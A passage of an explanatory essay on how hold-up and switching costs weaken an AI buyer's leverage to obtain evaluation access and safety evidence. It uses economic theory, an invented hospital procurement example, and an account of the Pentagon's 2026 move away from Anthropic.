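# Securing evaluation access to AI systems before buyers lose bargaining leverage

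## Why a buyer's bargaining power falls after signing

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from a provider, the company that develops or supplies the system. The organisation that buys the system and uses it in its own work is the deployer, or buyer. Providers usually know a good deal that buyers do not, such as how the system scored in internal tests, what went wrong at other customers' sites and what changed in the last update. All of this is safety evidence, which means anything that bears on whether the system is safe and works as claimed, including test results, logs, incident records, documentation and audit reports.

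A buyer that wants to check a system for itself needs evaluation access, the practical ability to test the system, from querying it to inspecting its internals. It may also want an audit right, a contractual or legal right to inspect the provider's system, records or conduct, in person or through a third party. Both take up the provider's staff time and risk embarrassing it, so a provider has reason to refuse unless refusing would harm it more. The buyer's main threat is to take its business elsewhere. That threat is strong while several providers are bidding but much weaker a year into the contract, when the buyer's staff have learned the system and other software depends on it.

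Economists have studied this problem, which they call hold-up, since the 1970s. Hold-up occurs when one side uses the other's relationship-specific investment to extract better terms after the two have signed. A relationship-specific investment is spending that loses much of its value if the buyer changes provider, such as spending on integration work or staff training. Early work on the theory used examples such as printing presses and car bodies, and asked why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Most of the theory applies to AI with little adjustment.

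### How hold-up works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to show how much one side of a contract can take from the other. The press's owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even at that price, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price, spread over the life of the machine, comes to $4,000 a day. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in only $1,000 a day. Once the press is installed, the owner therefore earns $3,000 a day more than the minimum needed to keep it there (5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000). Economists call that excess a quasi-rent, and it is the most the publisher can take.

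The publisher cannot take the whole $3,000 quasi-rent, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the same press on the same spot. But the first publisher can claim hard times and push the price from $5,500 down to almost $3,500 before the owner does better by changing customers. That $2,000 difference is the appropriable part of the quasi-rent, the part of the investment's value that the owner would lose by switching. With no second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be appropriable.

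In that version the customer holds up the supplier. Klein and colleagues thought the reverse might be more realistic. A newspaper that can't quickly get another press faces large losses if its press stops, so the press owner can demand more than $5,500. The owner can blame breakdowns or maintenance costs, and the publisher will struggle to disprove this. The buyer of an AI system is in the same position as the newspaper.

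In their best-known case, too, the supplier takes advantage of the customer. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which made it safe for Fisher to invest in specialised stamping machines. To stop Fisher from abusing the exclusivity, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, capped it by reference to what other carmakers paid, and sent disputes to arbitration. Then demand for closed bodies rose sharply. Fisher produced far more bodies per dollar of capital, but the formula did not adjust, and General Motors came to think it was paying far too much. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to the General Motors assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase, among others, later disputed this history, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

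A contract like the one with Fisher is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future events unaddressed or addresses them in terms a court cannot check. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, traced incompleteness to the limits of human foresight. He pointed out that these limits alone would do little harm, because honest parties could cover every gap with one general clause promising to disclose all relevant information candidly and to cooperate as events unfolded. The clause fails because some people will exploit it some of the time, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which people. In an AI contract, a promise to cooperate reasonably with safety reviews is a general clause of this kind, and it will not settle whether the provider may withhold last month's incident log.

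Williamson also described how competition falls away once the parties start work, which he called the fundamental transformation. There may be many qualified bidders at the outset. The winner and the buyer then invest in each other, and changing supplier would destroy the value of those investments. The losing bidders can therefore no longer compete on equal terms, which leaves the buyer with one supplier. Williamson's examples of such investments include specialised training, learning by doing and the shared shorthand that develops between two organisations, as well as machines. Much of this builds up while the contract runs, so the buyer's position weakens month by month, often with no single decision that anyone would think to question.

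In this account, either side can hold up the other. When one proposes a change, the other bargains for a share of the gain, and some worthwhile changes are never proposed because the haggling would use up the benefit. Williamson acknowledged that personal trust between the people who run the contract softens this problem. Waiting for the contract to end does not help, because the small-numbers relationship persists at renewal, when a buyer might have hoped for a fresh competition, as Williamson (2009) noted in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*.

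*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that when something comes up that the contract does not cover, the owner of the asset decides. It divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which are all the others and belong to the owner. Its simplest example is again a publisher and a printer. The two have agreed on a number of copies, the book sells well, and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not provide for. Here a printer who owns the press can hold up the publisher by refusing, and so gets a larger share of the profit from the extra copies. An AI provider usually owns the model and controls the servers and logs, so it can grant or refuse any test that the contract leaves out.

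In the main argument of the same article, Grossman and Hart assume that a company can audit an independent supplier as easily as its own subsidiary. But they concede in a footnote that the right to audit might sometimes be a residual right, one that a contract cannot fully convey. If that is true of AI systems, the provider keeps some control over access however well the audit clause is drafted.

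In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) defined ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useful only aboard one yacht, where a tycoon would value the service at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper, who controls the galley, and the tycoon, who is the only customer. An equal split gives each of them 80, which is less than the chef spent, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the value only with the tycoon, gets 120 and goes ahead. The skipper's control over access is therefore enough to stop the chef from learning a skill worth more than it costs.

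AI systems often involve several companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes supply chains in which the company facing the customer depends on a separate model provider and on the infrastructure companies behind it. The paper also notes that an application fitted to one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. A hospital whose vendor rents its model from another company may need permission from both before it can test anything.

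Software may not fully resemble a stamping machine, because standard interfaces make AI systems somewhat easier to swap. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a study of specialised AI firms that sell through general-purpose agents, accepts that open protocols make tools easier to connect. But it argues that a firm becomes more exposed the more it tunes its product to the way one platform works, whatever protocol it uses. One of its examples is OpenAI's plugin programme, which outside developers built for in 2023 and which OpenAI then ended unilaterally.

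*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) formally models a related problem for developers who build on an AI platform. In the model, developers invest more when they can take more of their work elsewhere, but they still invest too little as long as the platform captures part of the return. Hold-up can therefore reduce investment without eliminating it. By the same reasoning, a wary buyer would still buy AI, but would integrate it less deeply than if it could trust the terms to last.

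### A hospital group buys a system

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI system that reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. The amounts in this example are invented and cover a three-year contract.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Provider's margin on the contract, before any cost of access | 2.4 |
| Cost to the provider of giving evaluation access | 0.45 |
| Value of that access to the hospital group | 1.5 |
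| Amount by which the rival's system is worse for the group | 0.3 |
| Cost of switching after integration | 4 |

The rival quotes the same price and would include access.

Before signing, the group asks for access and the provider refuses. If the group went to the rival, it would lose 0.3 in quality but gain access worth 1.5, a net gain of 1.2, so its threat to leave is credible. The provider would lose 0.45 by conceding and its whole margin of 2.4 if it kept refusing, so it concedes and includes access in the quoted price.

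Suppose instead that the group first makes this request a year after signing, when the system is running and clinicians rely on it. Leaving would now cost the group 4.3 (4 for switching and 0.3 in quality) to obtain something worth 1.5. The group would lose 2.8 by carrying out its threat, and the provider can work that out too. This is lock-in, which means that the cost of switching (4) exceeds what the buyer would gain by leaving (1.5 minus 0.3, or 1.2). In the terms of the printing press example, the amount the provider could extract before the group left has risen from 0.3 to 4.3, though neither system has changed.

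The provider can profit by selling access instead of refusing it. Access is worth $1.5 million to the hospital group and costs the provider $0.45 million to supply, so there is a gain of $1.05 million to divide. An equal split, the rule Hart and Moore used for the yacht, gives each side $0.525 million and sets the price at 0.45 + 0.525 = $0.975 million. The group pays this for access it could have had within the original price. If a separate model developer could also block the tests, an equal three-way split would leave the group only $0.35 million of the gain, and it would pay $1.15 million.

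Equal division is a convention, and a provider that bargains hard could ask for anything up to 1.5. The switching cost matters more to the result. The group's threat is credible only while switching costs less than 1.2, so the switching cost of 4 could fall by more than two thirds without removing the provider's advantage. A real buyer would have to estimate this cost, and the estimate would be of little use after signing.

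Concern for its reputation can restrain a supplier from exploiting a buyer after signing. Klein and colleagues expected firms to rely heavily on reputation because contracts are expensive to write and litigate. It works when the present value of the future profit a supplier would lose by behaving badly exceeds what it would gain now. In the hospital case, the provider gains 0.975 by selling the access instead of giving it away, so reputation restrains it only if it expects to lose at least that much in later business. It might expect this if the group is a large customer or talks to other hospitals. The condition looks harder to meet when refusals happen in private correspondence, or when the provider is about to retire the product and has little future business in it to protect.

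### Could the parties trade access later?

A good objection to the story so far comes from the theory itself. In Grossman and Hart's model, once it is clear what needs deciding, the two sides renegotiate at no cost and always reach the efficient result. Ownership affects who gets the gain. It also affects how much each side invests beforehand, which is the source of the harm in their model. The hospital group still gets its access, for 0.975. The finance director has lost money by asking late, but the tests take place and the patients are no worse off.

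That conclusion depends on 0.45 being the provider's whole cost. Unlike a second print run, safety evidence may well have consequences for the seller's other customers. Suppose the hospital's tests show that the system ranks elderly patients too low. Other hospitals may hear of it and cancel, and a regulator may open an inquiry. Let L be the amount, also in $ million, that the provider expects the evidence to cost it elsewhere.

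Granting access now costs the provider 0.45 + L. After signing, the group will pay at most 1.5, so a sale is possible only if L is below 1.05. With an equal split, the price is 0.975 + L/2, which rises towards 1.5 as L approaches 1.05. Before signing, refusing access would lose the provider the contract and 2.4 with it, so it concedes access as long as L is below 1.95.

| Cost of the evidence elsewhere (L) | Group requires access before signing | Group asks after integration |
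|---|---|---|
| Below 1.05 | Access within the price | Access for 0.975 + L/2 |
| 1.05 to 1.95 | Access within the price | No access |
| Above 1.95 | Provider gives up the contract | No access |

In the middle row, the buyer has access only if the parties agree on it in advance. Many of the worrying cases will fall in that row, because a provider that suspects a serious fault will expect a high L, while one that expects a clean result has little to fear from the tests.

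The upper limit of 1.95 assumes that the group will not accept money in place of access. Once L exceeds 1.05, access costs the provider more than it is worth to the group, so the provider would rather pay. Before signing, it could offer a price cut slightly above 1.2, which would leave the group better off than with the rival and cost the provider less than the tests. After signing, it could offer to buy back the access right for anything over 1.5. A buyer that considers only its own finances will accept either offer. The middle row therefore describes a buyer that makes access a condition of award and then declines to sell it.

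A sensible buyer might turn down the money because a large part of L may be a gain to somebody else. When another hospital drops a faulty system, the provider loses a sale, but the hospital benefits by getting rid of a bad product. Two parties who bargain only over their own gains will count the provider's loss and ignore the hospital's benefit, so the sum of their interests is a poor measure of what a safety test is worth. Other parts of L, such as the harm to the provider from a leaked trade secret or a false alarm in the press, may benefit nobody.

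Bargaining can also fail when L is below 1.05. Grossman and Hart noted that costly renegotiation would create further inefficiencies, and they assumed that both sides know the same things. That assumption fits safety evidence badly, because the provider has a fair idea of what the logs contain and the hospital does not. The hospital may therefore offer too little for evidence that would have changed its decisions.

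*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests hold-up between AI agents, summarises research on whether terms agreed in advance can protect a buyer who later renegotiates. Options and damages for breach can protect an investment that raises the investor's own value, even if the parties are free to renegotiate. When the investment mainly benefits the other side, a contract open to renegotiation may protect it no better than having no contract. The hospital's integration work seems to be the first kind of investment, since it makes the system more useful to the hospital. A provider's spending on test tools for its customers seems to be the second kind, so a buyer has reason to specify those tools in the contract rather than hope the provider will build them.

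### Do low opening prices make up for it?

Another objection is that buyers who pay more later paid less at the start. Paul Klemperer developed models of this kind in the 1980s, and Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the simplest version in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two identical firms compete to serve one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer would have to pay s to switch firms. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer charges c₂ + s, the most it can charge without losing the customer. Both firms anticipate this, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the opening price falls to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as it would with no switching cost. This holds even if the customer is not far-sighted, as long as the sellers are.

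In the hospital group's case, with L at zero, the provider expects to make 0.525 from selling access later, and fierce competition would force it to cut its opening price by the same amount. The group then saves 0.525 at the start and pays 0.975 a year later, for a net outlay of 0.45, which is what the access costs to supply. By this reasoning, a buyer that failed to ask for access before signing has lost nothing.

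Farrell and Klemperer did not think that things usually work so well. Firms may spend their expected later profits on marketing instead of discounts, or may be unable to cut opening prices far enough, and they judged that, on balance, switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. They also noted that a seller can exploit locked-in customers through low quality just as well as through high prices, and that fixing the price in advance does not easily prevent this when future quality is hard to specify in a contract. Withholding safety evidence is an example of such low quality. The hospital still receives a system that ranks referrals, and may not find out for a long time what it is missing.

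The discount also goes to the buyer, who is not the only one at risk. Farrell and Klemperer remarked that competition for later profits can be efficient and still raise distributional problems, unless the people who end up locked in are the ones the sellers competed for. If L is 1.4, access would cost the provider 1.85, so it offers a price cut of 1.7 if the group drops the request. The group gives up tests it values at 1.5, for a net gain of 0.2, and the provider gains 0.15. Patients whose letters the system ranks too low get neither the tests nor a share of the 1.7. The group's 1.5 may include some of their interest, if its managers counted harm to their own patients when they valued the access, but it leaves out the patients of other hospitals that use the same system.

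## Estimating how hard it will be to leave a provider

The hospital group can credibly threaten to leave only while leaving costs it less than $1.2 million. It therefore needs to estimate its switching cost, which is the money, time and service it would lose by moving to another provider. A rough estimate is enough if it shows about when the cost will pass $1.2 million, because the group has to secure its terms before then.

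### Pricing the move

To estimate the cost of leaving a provider, a buyer first chooses which system it would move to and when, such as the losing bidder's system one year after signing. It then lists what it expects to have built, learned or promised by that date, removes whatever would work unchanged with the new system, and estimates what the rest would cost to redo. Past spending is a poor guide to that cost. Rebuilding an interface usually takes less time than building the first one, because the requirements are already known, but a second security review may take as long as the first.

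| Item | How to price it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Integration code | Developer hours to reconnect records, log-in and reporting systems | Partly in the pilot, mostly by launch |
| Prompts and agent workflows | Number in use × hours to rewrite and retest each | From the pilot, growing fastest after launch |
| Fine-tuned models | Preparing the data, training again and retesting | Launch and later |
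| Embeddings | Reprocessing the archive, then rechecking searches | Launch, then growing with the archive |
| Test suites | Hours to connect existing tests to the new system | Pilot, with additions later |
| Staff training | Staff × hours × hourly cost, plus slower work while they learn | Launch, then with each new group of users |
| Security approval | Fees and staff time for a new review, plus the delay | Pilot and launch |
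| Committed spending | Remaining minimum payments that the buyer cannot put to other use | By launch, then falling as the buyer uses it up |
| Bundling with a cloud or office suite | Discounts the buyer would lose on its other software | By launch, and again when the larger deal renews |

Most of these costs are for hours of work. An agent workflow is a series of steps that a model carries out using other software, such as reading a letter, looking up the patient and proposing an appointment. Suppose the group has 50 workflows and prompts after a year. If each takes 80 hours to rewrite and retest, at $125 an hour, that work would add $500,000 to the cost of leaving. Retraining 1,000 staff for eight hours each at $75 an hour would add $600,000.

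A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the buyer's examples. The provider usually keeps the resulting model, so the buyer can take away only the examples, and only if it saved them. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which software uses to find similar documents. Software can't compare embeddings from different models, so the group would have to convert its whole archive again if it switched. Five million letters of 800 tokens (word fragments) each come to four billion tokens, which would cost only $400 to convert at an assumed ten cents per million. But the new embeddings will match documents differently, so someone has to check that searches still find the right letters.

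Test suites make leaving only a little harder if the buyer writes them itself. For example, a set of referral letters, each marked with the correct urgency, will work with any provider's system, and only the software that feeds the letters in has to change. Committed spending and bundling don't require the buyer to repeat any work. Their costs are payments and lost discounts, which the provider could waive and a buyer can often bargain down before it signs.

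The next table shows, again with invented amounts, how the hospital group's switching cost of 4 builds up.

| Cost of leaving, $ million | End of pilot | Launch | One year after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration code | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompts and agent workflows | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned model and embeddings | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Test suite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Staff training | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
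| Security approval | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Committed spending and bundling | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Running both systems during the move | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

At the end of the pilot, the group would still gain 0.5 by switching to the rival, but at launch it would lose 1.7. Its threat to leave therefore stops being credible at some point between the two, probably before most of its clinicians have used the system. If the pilot comes before the main contract, the group's gain from leaving will already have fallen from 1.2 to 0.5 when the final negotiation begins.

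The cost of running both systems depends on how long the move takes. The table assumes $0.1 million a month for six months. If approval of the new system took a year, this cost alone would reach $1.2 million and cancel the group's whole gain from leaving.

A buyer can check its estimate by asking the losing bidder to quote a fixed price for taking over after a year. During the pilot, it can also move one workflow to a rival's model and time the work. Organisations that have left the provider, or seriously considered leaving, can tell the buyer more than contented customers can. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reasoned the same way when it asked cloud customers about the fees for moving data out. *Customer views on egress fees* notes that customers new to the cloud may have no direct experience to draw on, and that the CMA might give more weight to those who had considered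 switching.

The estimate should leave out work that staying would also require. Providers retire old models, and a buyer has to recheck its prompts and tests on the replacement even if it stays with the same company. If an upgrade forced the hospital group to redo its prompts, fine-tuning, embeddings and tests, its estimate would fall from 4 to 2.9. That is still far above 1.2, but an upgrade might briefly restore the freedom to leave for a buyer with lighter integration.

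### How often buyers move

Cloud computing, in which customers rent processing and storage, shows how a market like this can go wrong as it matures. After a long investigation, the CMA concluded in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that competition was not working well. *Actions on cloud and business software*, a later CMA paper, says that egress fees (charges for taking data out) and poor interoperability between clouds kept customers from switching or using several at once. Microsoft's licensing of its business software on the cloud also limited their choice. A hospital that buys its AI through the same company as its email and storage could face all of these problems.

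The CMA has since chosen a light remedy. The law firm Steptoe explains in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* that the regulator had seemed ready to investigate the cloud market further, but instead accepted promises from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and interoperability, which it will review after six months. According to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, free egress now covers UK customers who move a single service as well as those who leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud, entirely. That helps a buyer with large archives, but it would take little off the hospital group's 4, most of which is labour.

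The market for large language models looks far more fluid. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied use through APIs, the interfaces by which a customer's software sends requests to a model, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). Much of their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one standard interface. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of all use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis that this paper replaced, found that new models gained most of their users within weeks and that many apps used several models at once.

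These figures probably overstate how easily a hospital could change providers. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, which is one reason Lisk (2026) chose it for a study of demand, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*. Market shares can also change quickly without anyone leaving, if new customers choose new models. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took their users mainly from older versions of Sonnet, as one would expect if many customers upgrade without changing provider.

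The same study has data on individual firms from Microsoft's Azure service, whose customers are probably more established. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. But most firms with several models put over 90 per cent of their use through one of them, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that these firms were mainly experimenting. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so even a firm that spread its work evenly across models may still have had only one provider.

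As a more direct measure, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider within a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. This could reflect lock-in or satisfaction, since a customer whose provider keeps improving has little reason to leave. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, suggests that satisfaction can become lock-in. It argues that the first model to solve a real problem for users keeps them because they build workflows and habits around it.

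### A bare model and an embedded product

A developer who calls a model through a standard API can sometimes try another by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder when a product built around the model includes prompts, stored data, permissions and screens that staff have learned to use. One such product is Maven, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies to the US military to help analyse intelligence and select targets. It ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Maven also contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and people familiar with the work told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

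The hospital group is buying an embedded product, so two switching costs affect its access to evidence: its own cost of replacing the vendor (the 4 in the table) and the vendor's cost of replacing the underlying model, which may be much lower. If the model's developer is the one withholding test results, the vendor may be able to threaten to leave when the hospital group cannot. A buyer should therefore ask each bidder how long it would take to change models and whether it has ever done so.

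An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can be hard to replace without exposing the buyer to hold-up. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 such models that customers could rent from at least ten hosting companies. A buyer can leave any one host and keep the same model, or run the model itself and test it without asking permission. Removing the model from its products may still be slow. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes an investigation by two Republican chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, into American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. It began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and the software company Anysphere. The chairmen's November 2026 report warns that removing the models later would take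 years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published that month. The chairmen want restrictions soon, so a long estimate helps their case. Even so, most of the costs in the hospital's table would also arise with a free model.

### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, one of the world's most powerful buyers, had to replace an AI provider quickly. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic obtained its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings until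 early 2026, and quoted an official who described "a whoa moment" when the leadership discovered this dependence.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over how the Pentagon could use the model. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already tested each new Claude model themselves before approving it, so access to safety evidence was not in dispute. The case is relevant here because it helps show how hard it is to leave a provider.

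On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

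Many of the people who had to carry out the order expected it to take longer. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026), a Reuters report from March, says the head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still building workflows on Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement.

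The Pentagon's instructions allowed 180 days for the move, until 1 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The move had taken about seven months. Michael said it had gone very well, but as the official in charge he had reason to say so, and he gave no figure for the cost.

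Seven months is quick for an organisation of that size, and an ordinary buyer should not plan on matching it. Anthropic's rivals were eager to step in, and by 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The Pentagon also controls its own security approvals, which outsiders expected to be the slowest step, so it could presumably speed them up. It could order its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and begin winding that down. A hospital group would have to persuade its vendor to do the same, and probably pay for the work. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, but a buyer can't count on such help unless the contract requires it.

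Despite all its power, the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, and it left. Anthropic seems to have judged the concession worse than losing the contract, even though the threatened penalties went far beyond the loss of one customer.

Courts have since disagreed about whether those penalties were legal. On 27 August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had broken the procurement law that Hegseth invoked, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C.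 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute, since any provider might fall behind. The hospital group could partly avoid that mistake by keeping a second system tested and approved, which would shorten the six months of paying for both systems, but it would still have to retrain 1,000 people.

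## What lock-in does to disclosure and safety work

When a customer can't easily leave, a provider can charge for tests it would once have provided for free. It may also stop volunteering results and spend less on making the system safe. Economists worked out most of the reasoning about disclosure in 1981. The effect on safety work is a newer subject, and a paper from July 2026 models it mathematically.

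### Why a provider would reveal mediocre results

A provider with excellent test results has an obvious reason to show them to buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why a provider with mediocre results might show them too. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

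The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose providers of referral-ranking systems have tested them internally, and good, middling and poor results are equally common. The hospital group would pay $6 million for a system it knew to be good, $4 million for a middling one and $2 million for a poor one (these amounts are also invented).

| Providers that have shown their results | Possible quality of a silent provider | What the group would pay a silent provider, $ million |
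|---|---|---|
| None | Good, middling or poor | 4 |
| Good | Middling or poor | 3 |
| Good and middling | Poor | 2 |

If no provider discloses its results, the buyer pays each one the average value, 4. A good provider can get 6 by disclosing, so it does. The average among the silent providers then falls to 3, so a middling provider discloses too and gets 4. Only the poor providers remain, and they get 2 whether or not they disclose. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, the buyer knows the quality of every system without any law requiring disclosure.

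Grossman showed that unravelling does not need competition. A monopolist facing a rational buyer also discloses, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out and pays accordingly. The buyer does not need any experience with the seller, but it must be free to refuse or to pay less.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom pointed out that this requires the buyer to notice when something is missing. If a hospital doesn't know that a provider tested a system on elderly patients, it can't infer anything from the missing results.

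Milgrom also considered a buyer who doesn't have time to take in all of the salesman's data. In that case, the salesman presents the most favourable items. A procurement team that has time for eight test results out of forty will see the best eight. It can infer that the other 32 are no better than the worst of those eight, but it can't tell whether any of them was alarming.

### Where the argument breaks down

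Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality varies along a single dimension, and that buyers draw rational conclusions from silence. All three are questionable for AI purchases. For example, a system may rank urgent cancer referrals well and psychiatric ones badly, and different hospitals will care about different errors.

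A middling provider gains only 1 by showing its results, which leaves 0.55 after paying 0.45, the price of evaluation access in the hospital example. But the evidence may also lose it business elsewhere, the amount earlier called L. If L exceeds 0.55, the provider does better to stay silent, as long as buyers still treat silent providers as a mixture of middling and poor. Good providers still disclose if their own L is low enough, but the hospital can't tell which silent providers to avoid.

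Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many recipients were too trusting about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback. A hospital group that buys a system like this once every three years gets very little feedback.

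A seller can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads firms to collect less information, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A buyer that asks only for existing results may therefore encourage its provider to run fewer tests.

When quality is too hard to prove, a warranty can take the place of disclosure. In Grossman's second model, a seller that won't fully compensate the buyer for failure reveals that it expects failures. This kind of warranty works only if both sides can easily observe the failure, as when a car breaks down. If an AI system places an urgent letter too far down the list, months may pass before anyone notices, if anyone does.

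AI companies' public disclosures fall well short of full unravelling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the team had also changed many of the indicators. Companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that much of what developers know about their systems remains undisclosed.

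The three companies with the highest scores in the index all sell mainly to businesses, including IBM, which scored 95. Business customers may well ask harder questions, which would fit the theory. But three companies are little evidence, and Wan and colleagues thought the scores mostly reflected how much each company cared about transparency. The index also leaves out what providers show serious bidders in confidence, so it probably understates what a hospital group could learn before signing.

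### Silence after signing

Suppose the hospital group has signed at a fixed price for a system it believes is middling, worth 4. A year later the provider runs new tests and doesn't share the results. The group suspects the worst and thinks its system may be worth only 2. Moving to a middling rival at the same price would gain it 2, but switching costs 4, so it stays and keeps paying. The group has as much reason to distrust the provider's silence as it did during the bidding, but the provider now loses nothing by withholding the results.

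Once buyers are locked in, even a provider with good results has no reason to show them, because the price is already fixed. When good providers stop setting themselves apart this way, middling ones no longer face pressure to disclose. Buyers then can't learn much from a provider's silence, since both good and bad providers may not have bothered to report.

Some of the pressure may return at renewal, when the price can be renegotiated. A provider with good results can show them to justify a higher price, much as Grossman's monopolist would, and the group can offer less to one that doesn't disclose its results. The lower offer will have little effect if the provider believes the group would keep using the system anyway. Test results that arrive at renewal also come too late for patients whose letters the system misranked two years earlier.

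### A model of safety work under lock-in

Test results matter partly because they push providers to fix what the tests find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how much safety work a provider does when it expects its customer to be locked in. The model has a provider, a buyer, and a regulator that only applies a fixed rule.

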